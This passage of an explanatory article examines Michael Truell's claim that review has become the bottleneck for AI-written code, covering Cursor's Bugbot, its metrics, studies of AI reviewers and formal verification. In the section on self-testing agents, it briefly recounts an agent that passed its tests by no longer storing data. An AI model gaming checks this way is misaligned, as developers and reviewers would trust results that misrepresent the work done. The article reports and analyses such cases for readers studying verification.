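# Michael Truell on reviewing and verifying AI-written code

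## Why Truell says code review has become a bottleneck

Michael Truell founded Anysphere, the company behind the AI coding tool Cursor, in 2022 with Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, three others from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They released Cursor the following year. *Cursor's 25-year-old CEO is a former Google intern* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Truell interned at Google at 18 and was a billionaire at 25.

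Cursor began as a code editor, a program in which software developers read and write code. Its early versions mainly predicted the developer's next edit and turned written instructions into code. Later versions added coding agents, AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps, editing files and running commands.

Anysphere is now a subsidiary of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite business. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the sale was complete, and The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* gives the price as $60 billion. On 30 November SpaceX changed the product's name from Cursor to Grok Build, after its Grok family of AI models, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Truell was Anysphere's chief executive when he made his main statement about code review in December 2025. He is now senior vice president of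 AI software at SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI unit, according to Ehsan's *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (2026). Musk renamed the unit from SpaceXAI in October, as Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026).

### How a change gets into a product

Professional teams rarely let a developer change the shared code directly. Suppose a developer at an online shop has to change how the checkout applies discounts. She writes the new code in her own copy, then opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that her colleagues check before it joins the shared code. They see the proposal as a diff, which shows added lines, usually in green, and removed lines, usually in red.

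Automated tests run next. Many are unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected result on chosen inputs. For example, one might check that a £50 basket comes to £45 after a 10% discount. If the tests pass, a colleague reads the diff. This is code review, in which a person or program other than the author reads a proposed change. The reviewer may ask why the discount applies before tax, or point out that another part of the site still relies on the old calculation. The author answers and revises, sometimes over several rounds, until the reviewer approves and the team merges the change into the shared code. Releasing it to customers is often a separate step. If the change then causes trouble, the team can revert it, which means taking it back out.

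A change can wait at any of these points, and much of the wait is for another person to look at it. A review that needs only an hour of reading may take two days to finish.

### The "verification problem" of 2024

The idea that checking would become the hard part came up in an October 2024 interview with Cursor's four founders, more than a year before Truell put his name to it. In the interview, recorded in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team*, Truell spoke about the pleasure of speed. He imagined a developer watching Cursor propose one step after another and approving each with a keystroke, because the next five minutes of programming can sometimes be predicted from the last few. A developer working this way checks the code as it is written, reading and accepting a few lines at a time.

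His co-founder Lunnemark said the team often talked about "the verification problem". Diffs are fine for small edits, he said, but reading them becomes "a little bit prohibitive" when a change is large or spans several files. He suggested that an editor could grey out the repetitive parts of a diff and highlight the informative ones, or that a model could underline a likely bug in red. He also wanted a model to put the files in a logical order for the reviewer, rather than listing them from top to bottom as review tools did at the time.

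Asif argued that as models get smarter, they will propose bigger changes, which will give people more and more to verify. "I don't want to spend all my time reviewing code," he said.

Sanger complained that reviewers spend a long time trying to understand unfamiliar code and that review "often doesn't even actually catch that many bugs". He thought review could be better when AI writes the code. Ordinary review tools have to suit both the reviewer and the code's author, but when the author is a model, designers can build the tool entirely around the reviewer.

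Truell took no part in that exchange, and the three who did were not all raising the same concern. Asif was talking about the amount of checking, while Sanger was talking about how little a given amount achieves. Sanger's point is more awkward for anyone who wants to speed up review, because a faster version of a process that misses bugs may still miss them.

### What Truell said in December 2025

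On 19 December 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *Cursor acquires code review startup Graphite as AI coding competition heats up* that Cursor was buying Graphite, a company whose software helps teams review changes and decide when code is ready to ship. Truell told her that the way engineering teams review code was "increasingly becoming a bottleneck to them moving even faster". He said Cursor had made production code much quicker to write over the previous two and a half years, while most teams still reviewed code as they had three years before. Review was therefore taking up more of people's time as they spent less of it writing code.

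Graphite was nearly five years old. It had raised $52 million in March 2025 and served tens of thousands of engineers at more than 500 companies, including Shopify, Snowflake and Figma. Cursor paid for it in cash and equity, but the two companies did not disclose the price. They said Graphite would remain an independent product with closer ties to Cursor's editor. Truell promised that in 2026 it would be easier to go from writing code to having it reviewed, and that automated review would better reflect how a team works. Graphite's chief executive, Merrill Lutsky, described the goal as a single platform that runs from the first line of code to the merge. Cursor already had its own AI reviewer, Bugbot.

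Truell's best-documented remarks of 2026 touch on review only indirectly. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted him saying that users need to be able to "hand off whole projects" to agents, which would work for days and return something finished and tested. This strengthens Asif's point, because an agent that has worked for days may return a diff far larger than any the founders saw in 2024, and the person who receives it won't have watched it being written. Truell's answer seems to be that the agent should do much of the testing before anyone looks at the code. Meanwhile, the trade-press summary accompanying Smith (2026), *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, called verification the biggest bottleneck in AI-powered development, though that wording is the outlet's and not Truell's.

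### The arithmetic behind the claim

Truell argues that AI makes code faster to write, but review has not become faster. Review therefore takes a growing share of the work, and at some point it limits how much a team can finish.

For example, suppose a typical change once took six hours to write and two to review, and AI cuts the writing time to two hours.

| Invented case | Writing | Review | Total | Review's share |
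|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6 h | 2 h | 8 h | 25% |
| Writing three times as fast | 2 h | 2 h | 4 h | 50% |
| Writing takes no time at all | 0 h | 2 h | 2 h | 100% |
| Fast writing, slower review | 2 h | 3 h | 5 h | 60% |
| Fast writing, much slower review | 2 h | 6 h | 8 h | 75% |

Writing code has become three times as fast, but the whole job has become only twice as fast. Writing still takes two of the remaining four hours, so even a perfect code generator could only double the team's speed again. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 0.75 and *s* is 3, so the job is twice as fast, and no increase in *s* could make it more than four times as fast.

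The same sums explain why a company like Cursor would turn to review when it did. Halving the review time saves one hour in eight before AI, but one hour in four once AI has shortened the writing time, which is as much as halving the writing time again would save.

The last two rows show what happens if review time changes. Each AI-written change may take longer to check if it is larger or less familiar to the people reading it. With three hours of review, the team is still well ahead of where it started, but with six it no longer gains anything. Asif's prediction is a stronger claim than Truell's, because Truell's argument only requires review time to stay the same.

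Truell's statement also conflates a rising share of time with a bottleneck. In another invented case, a team of five works 40 hours a week, with three people writing and two senior colleagues reviewing. Before AI, the writers produce 20 changes a week and the reviewers could handle 40, so writing is the limit. With AI, the writers produce 60 but the reviewers can still handle only 40, so the queue grows by 20 changes every week. If all five instead split their time evenly between writing and reviewing, they finish 50 changes a week and no queue builds up. Review then takes half the team's hours but limits output no more than writing does. How much review constrains a real team depends on how many people are competent to approve a change, which varies widely between companies.

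### Does AI make writing faster?

When Truell made the claim, the evidence for its premise was mixed, and Nolan's report of the deal included some of the unfavorable findings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found in July 2025 that experienced developers were 19% slower with an AI coding assistant, though they believed they were faster. The consulting firm Bain & Co. had called the real-world savings from AI coding "unremarkable" that September. The favorable evidence was Truell's own figure, a 30% rise in engineering productivity at Salesforce, a Cursor customer.

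A 30% improvement is much smaller than the threefold speed-up in the invented case. In the same eight-hour job, with review still taking two hours, it would cut the total to a little over six hours and raise review's share from 25% to about 33%. That is a real shift, but it would hardly transform how a team works.

METR's result is out of date because it measured tools that predate the current generation of coding agents, but the gap it found between developers' sense of their speed and their measured times is still relevant. People who misjudge whether a tool speeds up their coding may also misjudge how much of their week they spend on review, so a general feeling among engineers that review now dominates their work would be weak support for Truell's claim.

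By 2026 researchers were reporting much larger effects on the amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI, and found that pull requests per developer doubled. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. These findings support what Truell had said earlier about the amount of code.

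### Has review stood still?

The title of the study by He and colleagues reads almost like something Truell would say, but one of the study's findings fits his view less well. Pull requests per developer doubled, yet the share that the firm later reverted did not rise.

If review capacity had been fixed, twice as many changes should have produced either a growing backlog or careless approvals and more reverts. The revert rate held steady, which counts against approvals careless enough to raise it but fits several other explanations. Reviewers may have worked faster, perhaps with AI help, or spent more of their week reviewing. They may also have read less closely without letting through faults serious enough to force a revert. Reverts are a coarse measure because they count only problems that somebody noticed, traced to a particular change and thought serious enough to undo, which leaves out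 code that is merely hard to maintain.

The firm's management had also asked for twice the output and counted pull requests, so developers could have met part of that target by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, which are also easier to review. The doubled count at this one company is therefore good evidence that a team can get far more changes through its process than before, but it doesn't reliably show how much more software the team built.

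Truell said that review "looks the same", which describes how teams review code. Even if that was true of most teams in December 2025, it doesn't show how many hours they spent on review. He gave no figures for the share of teams or the hours.

### Is review the limit?

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that coding activity rose by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%. At the top of that range, the activity behind each release more than doubled (2.8 divided by 1.3 is about 2.2). Something between writing the code and releasing it absorbed most of the extra effort.

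Review is an obvious possible cause, but there are others. Tests may be slow or unreliable. A team may release on a fixed monthly schedule however many changes are ready, or wait for a security team or a large customer to sign off. Some of the additional code may be experiments that nobody intended to ship, in which case nothing was holding it up. The releases may also have grown larger, so that a 30% rise in their number understates the increase in released code.

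The same researchers found that downloads did not rise to match either. Reviewers can hardly be blamed for that, because released software has already passed every internal check. If people don't want proportionately more software, or if the additional software is less worth having, the limit is demand or the choice of what to build. In that case, faster review would produce more releases without increasing demand for them.

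Deciding what to build also takes up some of the time spent on review. Truell said in the 2024 interview that real programming is messy and that it is sometimes unclear what counts as correct. A reviewer without a clear idea of what a change is for has to work that out before judging the code. That time is counted as review even though the problem began with whoever set the task, and a tool that points out bugs will save only some of it.

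If review is holding a team back, unread pull requests pile up and the wait for a first response grows. If deployment is the bottleneck, approved changes pile up unreleased. If the team is short of good ideas, nothing piles up, and developers finish their tasks and look for more. Totals for coding and releases can't distinguish these cases. The decisive test would be to speed up review alone and see whether releases increase.

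A team can also reduce its review backlog by reading less of the code, since review limits output only as long as people require it. How strictly they should require it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Truell does not recommend giving up review, and he has warned against vibe coding, by which he means having AI build software without looking at the code.

### Cursor's interest in the claim

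Truell described the bottleneck while explaining why he was buying a company that sells a product to relieve it. If review now holds engineering teams back, a customer who already pays Cursor to write code faster has a reason to pay it again to get that code approved. The claim also protects the original product. A manager who sees plenty of new code but few new releases might conclude that the coding tool was a disappointment, whereas Truell's explanation is that the tool worked and the delay comes later, in review. The sums involved have since grown. Ehsan reports that Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue between the closing of the sale in mid-August and the end of September 2026.

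None of this makes him wrong. His co-founders had described the problem 14 months before the Graphite deal, though they too were talking about features they hoped to build and sell. Truell also concedes that writing code faster yields less and less on its own, which a salesman might have preferred not to admit. Still, Graphite handles reviews for tens of thousands of engineers, so it presumably has records of how long pull requests wait and how that has changed since AI tools arrived. Those records would do much to settle the question, but neither Truell nor Lutsky offered any such figures when they announced the deal.

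## Bugbot: how Cursor's AI reviewer works and what its numbers show

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in October 2024, Truell gave a reason for building an AI bug-finder. He said that if AI is to build more and more of a system, it needs to "not just generate but also verify", or some of the problems with AI-written code will become "untenable".

Truell's co-founders thought the models of the time were bad at finding bugs. Sanger said even the best did poorly when simply asked to find one, and he blamed their training data. The web has vast amounts of code and discussion of code, but few examples of people finding and fixing real bugs. Asif thought the models could tell that code was suspicious but not how much it mattered. A small flaw is acceptable in an experiment but not in a database, so a reviewer that treats the two alike will either annoy people who are experimenting or let dangerous flaws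 into databases. Sanger added that telling a model to be as paranoid as possible didn't solve the problem.

Lunnemark described one way to get better training data. Inserting a bug into working code is easier than finding one, so a developer could train one model to insert bugs and a second to find them. The first model can produce as many examples as needed, each with a known answer. But the second model learns to find the kinds of mistakes the first one makes, which may differ from those of programmers or coding agents. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a related 2024 study in which McAleese and colleagues tested trained "critic" models on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. The critics caught more bugs than unaided people did, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic made fewer of these false reports than the critic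 did alone.

Truell was more interested in what the product might look like. One version would be a small, fast model that runs in the background and tries to spot bugs. The other would be for a bug the developer already knows about and badly wants to fix, where it might be worth spending $50 or more on computing. He also said that people find it hard to spot a bug by staring at a file, so a large model should be able to run the program, read traces (records of what the program did as it ran) and step through it with a debugger, which pauses the program for line-by-line inspection.

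### From voting to investigation

Bugbot, which Cursor took out of beta in July 2025, falls between Truell's two versions. It looks for bugs nobody has noticed yet, but it was designed to run on a finished pull request. Kaplan, Danilek and Varma reported in *Bugbot 已脫離測試版*, the Chinese text of the launch announcement, that Bugbot had already reviewed more than a million pull requests and found over 1.5 million issues.

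Cursor described Bugbot's design in *Building a better Bugbot*, published in January 2026. The first version followed a fixed sequence of steps. It sent the same diff to a model eight times in parallel, shuffling the changes so that each pass would read them differently. It then grouped reports of the same bug and discarded any bug that only one pass had reported. Another model checked the remaining reports for false alarms before Bugbot posted them as comments.

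To see why voting helps, suppose each pass has a 50% chance of reporting a particular real bug and a 5% chance of raising a particular false alarm. If the passes are independent and at least two of *n* must agree, a report with probability *q* per pass survives with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ − *nq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹. With eight passes, the chance of reporting the real bug rises from 50% to about 96%, while the chance of raising the false alarm rises only from 5% to about 6%.

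Real passes are not independent, though. If the model misunderstands a library function the same way every time, all eight passes will raise the same false alarm, and it will survive the vote. Voting also discards real bugs that are hard to see, because a bug that each pass notices only 5% of the time is no more likely to survive than a false alarm raised equally often.

The largest improvement came when Cursor replaced the fixed sequence with an agent that decides what to look at. In the online shop example, rereading the diff won't reveal the conflict because the diff doesn't show the other part of the site that still relies on the old discount calculation. An agent can search for everything that uses the changed code and open those files. Cursor had previously tried to stop the model from raising too many doubts, but it now tells the agent to investigate anything suspicious and relies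 on tools and later checks to filter out false alarms.

Teams can write their own rules for Bugbot, for example to flag risky changes to a database. Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that Bugbot can also learn rules from downvotes on its comments, developers' replies, and human reviewers' comments about problems it missed. It drafts candidate rules, tests them against new pull requests, and activates those with enough supporting evidence. If an active rule starts to get bad reactions, Bugbot can switch it off. Users had turned the feature on in more than 110,000 code repositories, and Bugbot had generated over 44,000 rules. Bugbot also has a feature called Autofix, which starts a coding agent in the cloud to fix the problems Bugbot finds.

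In June 2026 Cursor shifted its emphasis to speed. Its *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* announced that 90% of reviews took less than three minutes and that developers could run Bugbot before sending their code to colleagues. This brought Bugbot closer to the fast checker Truell had imagined. According to Digital Applied's *Cursor Bugbot Reviews in 90 Seconds* (2026), which repeats Cursor's figures, the average review time fell from about five minutes to 90 seconds, and the average number of bugs found per review rose from 0.56 to 0.62. An average of 0.62 means that at least 38% of reviews find no bugs.

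Cursor added two more bots in September 2026. Lalkaka introduced them in *Bots for the last mile* with the remark that "Writing code is no longer the slow part." Security Reviewer follows a user's input through the code to check whether an attacker could misuse it, then describes the possible attack and proposes a fix. Cursor says that developers accept 60–70% of its comments, up from 45–50%. Rollouts monitors changes after they are merged. It reads the diff before the merge and writes a plan of what to monitor, then compares the live system with its earlier behavior. If something gets worse, it names the change it suspects and, depending on its settings, alerts the author, pauses the release or prepares a reversal for someone to approve. Rollouts can therefore catch some bugs that reviewers miss, though some customers may encounter them first.

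### What the resolution rate measures

Cursor's main measure of Bugbot is its resolution rate, the share of its comments that developers have addressed by the time they merge the change. An AI model makes that judgment by checking each comment against the final code. The rate was 52% in July 2025. About 40 major experiments had taken it above 70% by January 2026, and Zhao later put it at 78.13%, alongside figures for five rivals:

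| AI reviewer | Resolution rate | Pull requests analyzed |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | 78.13% | 50,310 |
| Greptile | 63.49% | 11,419 |
| CodeRabbit | 48.96% | 33,487 |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.69% | 24,336 |
| Codex | 45.07% | 19,384 |
| Gemini Code Assist | 30.93% | 21,031 |

These samples are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. But Cursor used only public repositories and doesn't appear to have run the six products on the same pull requests. Teams that choose Bugbot may be more inclined to act on comments. A product that also suggests documentation improvements will probably have more of its comments ignored than one that reports only crashes, even if both find crashes equally well. Cursor also chose the measure, ran the judge and had spent months tuning Bugbot to score well on that measure.

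An AI reviewer can raise its resolution rate by flagging only near-certain bugs. This probably does not fully explain Bugbot's rise from 52% to over 70%, since Cursor reports that the number of resolved bugs per pull request more than doubled over the same period. But neither figure includes the bugs that Bugbot did not flag.

In an invented project, Bugbot leaves 60 comments, each about a different problem, and developers resolve 47 of them, a resolution rate of 78%. If the code contained 200 real bugs, Bugbot missed at least 140 of them, or at least 153 if the 13 unresolved comments were false alarms. A noisier reviewer that left 200 comments, of which developers resolved 120, would score only 60% and rank below Bugbot in Cursor's table. But if those 120 were all real bugs, developers would have fixed more than twice as many as they did with Bugbot.

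Zhao treats unresolved comments as false positives, which understates Bugbot's accuracy. A developer may agree with a comment but fix the bug in a later pull request, or decide that the bug doesn't matter in an experiment, as in Asif's example. Counting resolved comments as correct can overstate Bugbot's accuracy. Cursor's product page describes Bugbot as a "mandatory pre-merge check for thousands of teams", and a developer in a hurry may make a harmless edit just to clear a comment. Autofix may make resolution even weaker evidence that a comment was correct, because a comment can now count as resolved after one AI system has raised the problem, another has changed the code and a third has judged the result.

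Many comments from AI reviewers are not about bugs. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) classified the comments that reviewer bots left on AI-written pull requests and put only 14% in its bug-fix category. Bugbot focuses on bugs, so bug fixes presumably make up a larger share of its comments.

Customers' reports are more encouraging but hard to evaluate, because Cursor selected them. In the launch announcement, Rippling's head of AI engineering said Bugbot saves 40% of the time spent on reviews, and an engineering leader at Discord said it finds real bugs after people have approved the code.

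### How many bugs do AI reviewers miss?

Counting missed bugs requires code whose bugs are already known. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft built a test from 1,000 past pull requests in 98 open-source projects. In half of them a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half someone had found it afterward. The researchers gave each change to an AI agent without telling it that there was a bug, then checked whether the bug was among the agent's five most important findings.

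The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Sanger's 2024 complaint is out of date. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Adding it to the original reviewers would have raised the share of bugs caught from 50% to 82.1%.

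Scores fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two large private codebases. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Agents also did worse on large changes, which matters for Truell's plan to hand whole projects to AI. They were better than human reviewers at finding severe bugs but worse at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

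*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reported much lower scores than Yang and colleagues did. It tested nine systems on 174 pull requests from Python projects, each with one known defect, and the best systems found about a third of the defects. Part of the gap probably comes from its older models, such as GPT-5.2, and its simpler reviewers, which mostly worked from the diff instead of exploring the code. That would fit Cursor's finding that switching to an agent helped Bugbot most.

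Gemini Code Assist, Google's reviewer, had results close to those in the invented example. The AI judges in the *CR-Bench-v2* study rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. Pereira and colleagues advise teams to use AI reviewers to help people, not to decide what gets merged. A mandatory Bugbot check fits that advice as long as a person still has to approve the change.

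GitHub, which sells the rival Copilot reviewer, has its own benchmark, introduced in *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026). In October 2026 the top entry, one of Copilot's own settings, had found 26% of the confirmed issues, and 87.8% of its comments were correct, according to Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes online. GitHub estimates that an updated version of the same setting catches 61% of issues in its tests on live pull requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*). The 26% and 61% figures come from different sets of issues, so the difference between them doesn't measure improvement.

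Neither Yang and colleagues nor Pereira and colleagues tested Bugbot, so the 71.9% is not a Bugbot result. The best agent in the Microsoft study took almost ten minutes and cost $2.97 per review, whereas Bugbot averages 90 seconds. Cheaper systems can still do well, since one small model in the same study achieved 78% of the best agent's score at 21% of its cost. Cursor could show how Bugbot compares by running it on these public tests.

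Finding more bugs may not relieve the bottleneck either. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find additional minor problems but did not help them find additional serious ones or save time. They also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at companies, where developers acted on many automated comments but pull requests took longer to close on average. Both studies predate the best current reviewers, but they are still a reason to want measurements behind claims like Rippling's 40%.

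### Should an AI system review its own work?

People who misunderstand a task often miss the resulting mistakes when they check their own work, so teams ask someone else to review it. Critics raise the same concern about AI reviewing AI-written code. The concern is strongest when one model both writes and reviews the code, and the reviewer can see the conversation in which the writer justified its choices. The reviewer may then accept a mistaken assumption along with the code. Two different models can also make the same mistake if both rely on the same misleading description of the change.

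This objection could apply to Bugbot. The launch version combined what Cursor considered the best available models, but Digital Applied reports that the June 2026 version runs on Composer 2.5, Cursor's own coding model. Developers who write code with Composer may therefore be using the same model to review it, unlike those who write with another company's model.

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, raised the objection against Anthropic, whose Claude models both write and review most of the code for its programming tool. In the blogger's own records, a second model had reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. That is a striking proportion, but it comes from one developer's work, and another pass by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. Anthropic's own results look good so far. As paddo notes, the company more than doubled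 the number of changes it merged between June and September 2026, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the comparison missing from paddo's records. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. GitHub's gain from mixing was smaller. At the same budget of $3 per review, models from two companies together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model setup.

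Whether review by a second model helps depends heavily on which model does it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems, then review and rewrite each other's work and their own. Claude's review raised the share of Codex's programs that worked from 71.6% to 89.7%. Codex's review of Claude's programs lowered it from 91.4% to 82.8%, because Codex broke more working programs than it repaired. When the models reviewed their own programs, Codex raised its share to 84.5%, while Claude repaired three programs and broke three others. A weaker model reviewing a stronger model's code can evidently do more harm than the stronger model reviewing its own, at least when the reviewer can rewrite the code.

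Little evidence suggests that AI reviewers are deliberately lenient toward code from their own company's agent. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that three of four reviewer bots left 58–65% more comments, on average, on pull requests from their own company's coding agent than on those from other agents. However, a bot that comments often can still miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code.

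A fresh session, in which the reviewer sees only the finished work, is the easiest safeguard, but it made no significant difference in Song's experiment. Access to the wider codebase should help more with bugs that the diff doesn't reveal. Running the code gives the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on how any model reads it. If the program crashes, the writer and reviewer were wrong to expect it to work. Even the best agent Yang and colleagues tested spent only 9.7% of its steps running code. In January 2026 Cursor said it planned to let Bugbot run code to check its own reports, much as Truell had suggested 15 months earlier when he talked about traces and debuggers.

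## What testing and formal verification can and cannot settle

In an August 2025 interview with Newton, *Why tech is racing to adopt AI coding*, Truell said AI had done so well at programming partly because programming is "pretty verifiable". A model can write code, run it, and then "see the output and decide if it's actually what you want". AI companies use this in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does. But running a program is much easier to automate than deciding whether it does what somebody wanted.

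Truell added that models would have to learn to use the finished software, clicking its buttons as a customer would. Some faults show up only that way, such as a checkout page that calculates the right total but has a banner covering the pay button. He named this as one of the obstacles to fully automating programming, and he thought it would take time.

### Agents that test their own changes

Cursor released agents that could do this about six months later, on 24 February 2026, and announced them in *Cloud Agents with Computer Use*. Each agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer set up to run the customer's code. The agent edits the code, starts the application, and uses it by clicking and typing. If something fails, it changes the code and tries again. It then opens a pull request with videos, screenshots and logs of what it did. By the launch, cloud agents were creating more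 than 30% of the pull requests Cursor merged into its own code, according to Nelle and Robbins in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*.

Nelle gave an example on the Latent Space podcast *Cursor's Third Era*. He had asked an agent for a clearer error message when a user tries to save a password or other secret that is too long. Without being told how to test the message, the agent opened the browser's developer tools, used them to put 5,000 copies of the letter A into the box, and pressed save.

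Nelle said that watching a video is a much easier place to start than "some giant diff", but no substitute for reviewing the code. Videos also help him choose between attempts by different models, because he will watch four 20-second videos but would not want to read four 700-line diffs.

These tests share the weakness of self-review, because the agent that wrote the code also decides what to test and may overlook the same case twice. Nelle and Robbins describe a request for a label that tells developers how many errors a checking tool has found. The agent made the label read "No linter errors" for none and "Found N errors" otherwise, then tried it successfully on a clean file and on a file with several errors. Nelle and Robbins don't mention a trial with exactly one error, when the label they describe would read "Found 1 errors".

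Misunderstandings are worse because the agent can repeat them in its tests. Suppose the online shop wants to give 10% off orders over £50, counting only the goods, but the agent assumes that the £50 includes delivery. A customer with £48 of goods and £5 of delivery gets a discount by mistake. The agent also writes its test for that basket to require the discount, so the test passes, and the video shows the code working as the agent planned.

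Tests written by the code's own author catch slips, where the code fails to do what the author meant. They are more useful when someone else has specified what the code should do. The blogger Benjamin Congdon counts writing tests among the first jobs that felt safe to delegate to AI, because models are good at turning an English description into test cases.

An agent can also pass a test in a way that nobody intended. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed its tests. One traditional safeguard, raised by the host of Latent Space, is to write the test first, watch it fail, and only then write the code that makes it pass. This rules out a test that passes no matter what the code does.

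Cursor has a command that follows the same pattern for bugs. The agent reproduces the bug on video, fixes it, and then records the same steps again. A person has usually already seen the behavior and called it wrong, so the standard of correctness doesn't come from the agent. With a new feature, the agent has to judge correctness by its own reading of the request.

### What Truell and Lunnemark disagreed about

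Even good tests cover only some of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need almost 585 years to finish. Formal verification instead uses a computer-checked proof that the program meets its specification, a statement of what the program is supposed to do. The proof covers every input, but someone has to write the specification in a mathematical language.

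Lunnemark argued for formal verification on the Lex Fridman Podcast in October 2024. Once everything has a proof, he said, developers can change whatever they like and know for certain that they have not introduced a bug. He predicted that people would stop writing tests. Instead, a developer would write a function, a model would suggest a specification, and the developer would review the specification while another model proved that the function met it. He expected this to happen for most functions.

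Truell had doubts about formal verification. He asked whether intent that is hard to specify would also be hard to prove, and whether anyone could produce the proof even with a specification. When Lunnemark told him the specification would be formal, not in ordinary language, Truell replied that some of what matters to people will not be "easily well specified in the spec language". He thought this might be an argument against the idea that formal verification is all you need, but he said "sure" to using it in place of something like unit tests.

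Lunnemark answered that specification languages could evolve to capture more. He also thought proofs of entire codebases should be possible, since researchers had already verified systems from C code through the compiler to the hardware. But he agreed that "this specification problem is a real problem".

Truell's main objection has three steps:

1. A proof establishes that the code meets its formal specification, and nothing more.
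2. People want things from software that are hard to express in a specification language.
3. So a program can have a valid proof and still not be what people wanted.

His doubt about whether anyone can produce the proofs is a separate matter, because all three steps would hold even if proofs took no effort to produce. Lunnemark's own plan also keeps a human reviewer, who reads the specification instead of the code. That saves time only if the specification is easier to check than the code.

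### Proofs have become much cheaper

Writing proofs used to be so expensive that the quality of the specification hardly mattered to most companies. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code as of 2009. Proving them correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day of expert work and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Kleppmann argues that for most software, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them.

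Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would reverse this and make formal verification mainstream. He argued that models were getting good at writing proofs, and that invented steps do little harm because the proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. He thought AI also increases the need for proofs, since it produces so much code that people would otherwise have to review. He would "much rather have the AI prove to me" that its code is correct. Developers could then ignore the code, as they already ignore the machine code that a compiler produces.

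His prediction about cost has held up well. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform for the project. According to Anthropic's technical report, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

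That one line is the specification: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians had agreed on it for centuries, and anyone who can read it knows what the 13 million lines prove without reading them. Very few applications have a goal that short or that settled, so although the result is strong evidence that AI can write very long proofs, it is almost no evidence about whether AI can work out what software should do.

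Results on software are also impressive. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how many Claude agents worked in parallel to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. Their work runs to 1.6 million lines, eight times the length of the 2009 seL4 proof. The length hardly matters as long as the proof checker accepts the proof and the final theorem is the right one, although slow checking delays further work.

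Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with large numbers of unusual inputs, so a lot of testing had probably missed the bugs. Security is a favorable case for proof, though. Many security properties, such as never reading memory that belongs to something else, are much the same for any program, so they can be stated without working out what a particular library is for. A library can have all these properties and still give wrong answers.

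Agents have more trouble when they must write a whole program and its proof together. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on projects with several interdependent parts and found in August that they "still fall short". Truell's doubt about feasibility is therefore still somewhat justified for large applications, but much less so than in 2024.

### Proving the wrong thing

Livshits's *The Specification Spectrum* (2026) contains an example that goes wrong in an instructive way. The essay recommends property-based testing, in which a tool generates thousands of random inputs and checks that a general rule holds for all of them. Its rule for a function that sorts a list is that no item in the result may be larger than the next one:

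result[*i*] ≤ result[*i* + 1]

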